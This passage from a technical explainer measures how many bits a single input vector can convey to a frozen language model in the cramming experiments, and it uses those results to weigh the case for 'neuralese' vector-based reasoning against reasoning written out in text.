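If the vector reduces the excess, the gain is larger than the mutual information. Kuratov and colleagues used 50 book passages of each length. If the 50 passages of one length were the only possible texts, and equally likely, the mutual information would be at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. The gain would still be in the thousands of bits, because the model assigns probability to many texts besides those 50. Nobody knows the true entropy of books in general, so we can't tell how much of the 2,120-bit gain is mutual information.

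Random words avoid this problem because the researchers chose their distribution. If all 100,000 words are equally likely, a text of n words has an entropy of 16.6n bits, and

I(T;M) ≥ 16.6n − H_LM+vector.

This is the bound that Pimentel and colleagues used for probes, except that it uses the true entropy instead of an estimate. McAllester and Stratos's limit doesn't apply, because it concerns methods that must work for every distribution. The frozen model also can't have memorized newly generated random words the way a trained probe might memorize its labels, so information about which words were drawn must come from the vector.

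Kuratov and colleagues give the length of these texts in tokens, not words, so computing the bound requires assuming a number of tokens per word. At 2.5 tokens per word, the longest random text for Llama-3.2-1B, with 316 tokens, would contain about 126 words and have an entropy of about 2,100 bits. After subtracting the small remaining cross-entropy, the bound would be somewhat below the reported gain of 2,265 bits. The mutual information could be higher than the bound, since a vector may identify a text that this model can't reproduce from it.

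### Adding one token at a time

In step 2 of the search, the model always sees the correct preceding tokens, but when it generates text freely, it continues from its own output. Tarasov and colleagues found that vectors that gave Llama-3.1-8B 99.1% accuracy on 1,568 tokens with correct preceding tokens matched only 0.4% of the text in free generation. The few errors in the first case were mostly in the first two tokens, and in free generation a wrong start led the model away from the rest of the text. Such errors barely reduce the information gain, because a first token with a probability of 1/8 lowers it by only 3 bits out of thousands.

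An alternative, progressive cramming, starts with a single token. It adjusts the vector until the model predicts that token correctly, adds the next one, and continues until the search can no longer get every token right within a fixed number of steps. Llama-3.1-8B reached 1,438 tokens on average, with a gain of 4,391 bits. The stricter criterion lowered the original result only modestly. Tokens to which the model assigned lower probability generally took more steps to add (a rank correlation of 0.59), which supports measuring capacity in bits.

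The paper's main comparison lists free generation from these vectors as perfect, but an appendix reports 68.5% accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B. The search stops as soon as the correct token is slightly ahead of the next most likely one, and tiny arithmetic differences during free generation can reverse their order. Requiring a larger lead, and focusing the search on tokens without one, raised accuracy to 100% but reduced the length to 700 tokens. Tarasov and colleagues prefer to use the same arithmetic during the search and free generation, which recovered most of the lost tokens.

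The gain can also understate what a vector conveys. In one test, the model's scores were divided by a temperature before the search loss was computed. At a temperature of 0.1, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,557 tokens with a gain of 2,141 bits, while at 0.75 it reproduced 1,509 tokens with a gain of 4,834 bits. The correct tokens still ranked first at 0.1, but the model's probabilities for them, computed without the temperature, were lower. Applying the same temperature when measuring the cross-entropy would recover most of the missing bits.

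How much a vector can convey also depends on the model that reads it. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained what was left. It reproduced 97 tokens from a vector with one layer and 400 with four. The full 32-layer model reproduced 1,438, although the vector was the same size in every case.

The models could reproduce a text from a vector, but this didn't help them use the text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, Llama-3.1-8B normally scored 61.9%. It scored 40.8% when a vector for the prompt was placed before the prompt. Guessing gives 25%. On a test that required written answers, compressing the entire prompt into a vector reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while a random vector reduced it only slightly. Blocking access to the vector in the first several layers restored the HellaSwag score, but the model could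 no longer reproduce the text.

### The argument for neuralese

These measurements bear on a forecast about how AI systems will reason. Language models usually work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, which people can read. A model using "neuralese" would instead pass vectors from one step to the next. An early example is Coconut, which Shibo Hao's team built from GPT-2. The team looped the final hidden state back into the model instead of converting it into one of about 50,000 tokens (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

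*AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development published in April 2025, describes text as a severe bottleneck for reasoning. It assumes a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so a token holds at most log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits. This is about the size of one 16-bit number, and a hidden state contains thousands of them. Passing the hidden state back into the model could therefore transmit "over 1,000 times more information". A hidden state of 4,096 such numbers has 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many as a token.

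As stated in the scenario, a transformer can already look up its activations at earlier tokens. The bottleneck applies to passing results from late layers back to early ones, which a model must do when a chain of reasoning needs more steps than the model has layers.

This count measures storage. Storing the same activations as 32-bit numbers would double the ratio to nearly 8,000, even if the model computed nothing new. The information transmitted depends on how many different values the next step can distinguish, so Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, count only the "reliable bits per dimension". *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), which replaces the output of an AI agent's tools with vectors, also counts only distinguishable values. It adds that the usable amount depends on how well the compressor writes the vectors and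 how well the agent reads them.

If each of 4,096 independent coordinates carries 1 bit, like the noisy neuron earlier, the vector carries 4,096 bits, or about 250 times as much as a token. To carry 1,000 times as much as a token, the vector needs about 4 bits per coordinate. By Shannon's formula, this requires the standard deviation of the noise to be no more than about 6% of the signal's.

In a deterministic system such as Coconut, the prompt completely determines every vector, so the vectors contain no information that the prompt lacks. They pass on the results of earlier computation, which the next pass through the model may have too few layers to repeat. The vectors help by making these results usable, and vector size sets only a loose upper limit on that benefit.

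The cramming results partly support the argument. A gain of 4,866 bits is 287 times the most that one token from Llama's vocabulary can hold, well short of 1,000 times. But tokens in ordinary prose carry much less than their maximum. SmolLM2-1.7B, for example, needed only about 4 bits per token for book passages. At that rate, one well-chosen vector supplied as much information as more than 1,000 tokens of ordinary prose.

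### Noise and error correction

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* includes one reply to the bandwidth calculation, which is that tokens may already capture the distinctions between hidden states that matter, so discarding the rest does no harm. It also paraphrases the researcher Eric Drexler's opposing argument that it would be strange if the best language for machines that can use vectors consisted of tokens representing the sounds people make. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a vector can in principle represent several possible next steps at once because it isn't limited to one word.

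Another argument for tokens is that discrete symbols make errors easier to correct. Suppose a model stores the answer to a yes-or-no question as 1 or −1, and each reasoning step adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. After 100 steps, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 2, and the sign is wrong 31% of the time. If the model instead rounds the value to 1 or −1 after every step, the chance of a wrong answer falls to about 3 in 100,000. Choosing a token is a form of rounding that removes small errors in the hidden state before they accumulate.

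However, this advantage comes from rounding, which doesn't require words or a 17-bit limit. A network could learn to push 1,000 of its activations towards 1 or −1 and pass on 1,000 bits per step, about 60 times as much as a token. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that if such networks had to learn their own discrete bottlenecks, they would gain less from abandoning text.

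*SCOPE* (2026), a paper on theorem proving, reports a test in which a model repeatedly applied a mathematical operation to an internal state. When the model passed the state along as continuous vectors, later steps could barely read it. When it converted the state into discrete tokens, the final result was readable at every depth tested. The paper concludes that a state must be converted back to discrete symbols to stay readable, but the test covered only one task and one set of training methods, which is too little to establish a general rule.

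### Vectors that a model produces itself

Kuratov and colleagues found their vectors by adjusting them up to 5,000 times to reproduce a known text. A model that reasons in vectors has to produce each one in a single pass, without knowing the right answer. Kuratov and colleagues report that networks trained to compress text into vectors without such a search typically store about ten tokens per vector without loss. Cramming therefore shows that a frozen model can receive thousands of bits through one input vector, but not that a model can produce such vectors or reason with them.

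The poor HellaSwag scores don't show that it can't, either, because Tarasov and colleagues optimized their vectors only for reproducing text and left the model's weights unchanged. A system like Coconut instead trains the model to use the vectors it produces.

Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence from GPT-2 models trained on school math problems. The table shows the highest accuracy for each reasoning method.

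| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 18.7% |
| Write out the steps | 43.1% |
| One vector per step, trained so that a decoder can recover the written step | 34.9% |
| Two vectors per step, trained in the same way | 39.1% |

Models that used vectors but were trained only on final answers did no better than models that answered directly. When Chen and colleagues replaced every token of the written reasoning with a vector, the model was almost as accurate as with written steps, but not more accurate.

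They also froze the trained models and trained a separate decoder to recover the written steps from the vectors. Its errors grew along the chain, so the later vectors contained less recoverable information about their steps. Training methods that made the steps easier to recover also tended to give more accurate answers. This correlation can't establish Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the mutual information retained in the vectors strictly limits reasoning ability. The decoder gives only a lower bound on that information, and a vector could contain a useful result in a form that doesn't match the written step.

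In these experiments, a vector could store far more than a token, but the models still reasoned better in text. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and larger models may learn to use vectors better. *AI 2027* reported that, to its knowledge, no leading company had yet adopted neuralese in its frontier models. It guessed that the gains were still too small to justify less efficient training. Training is less efficient because a model that feeds vectors back into itself can't process all the tokens of a training text in parallel.
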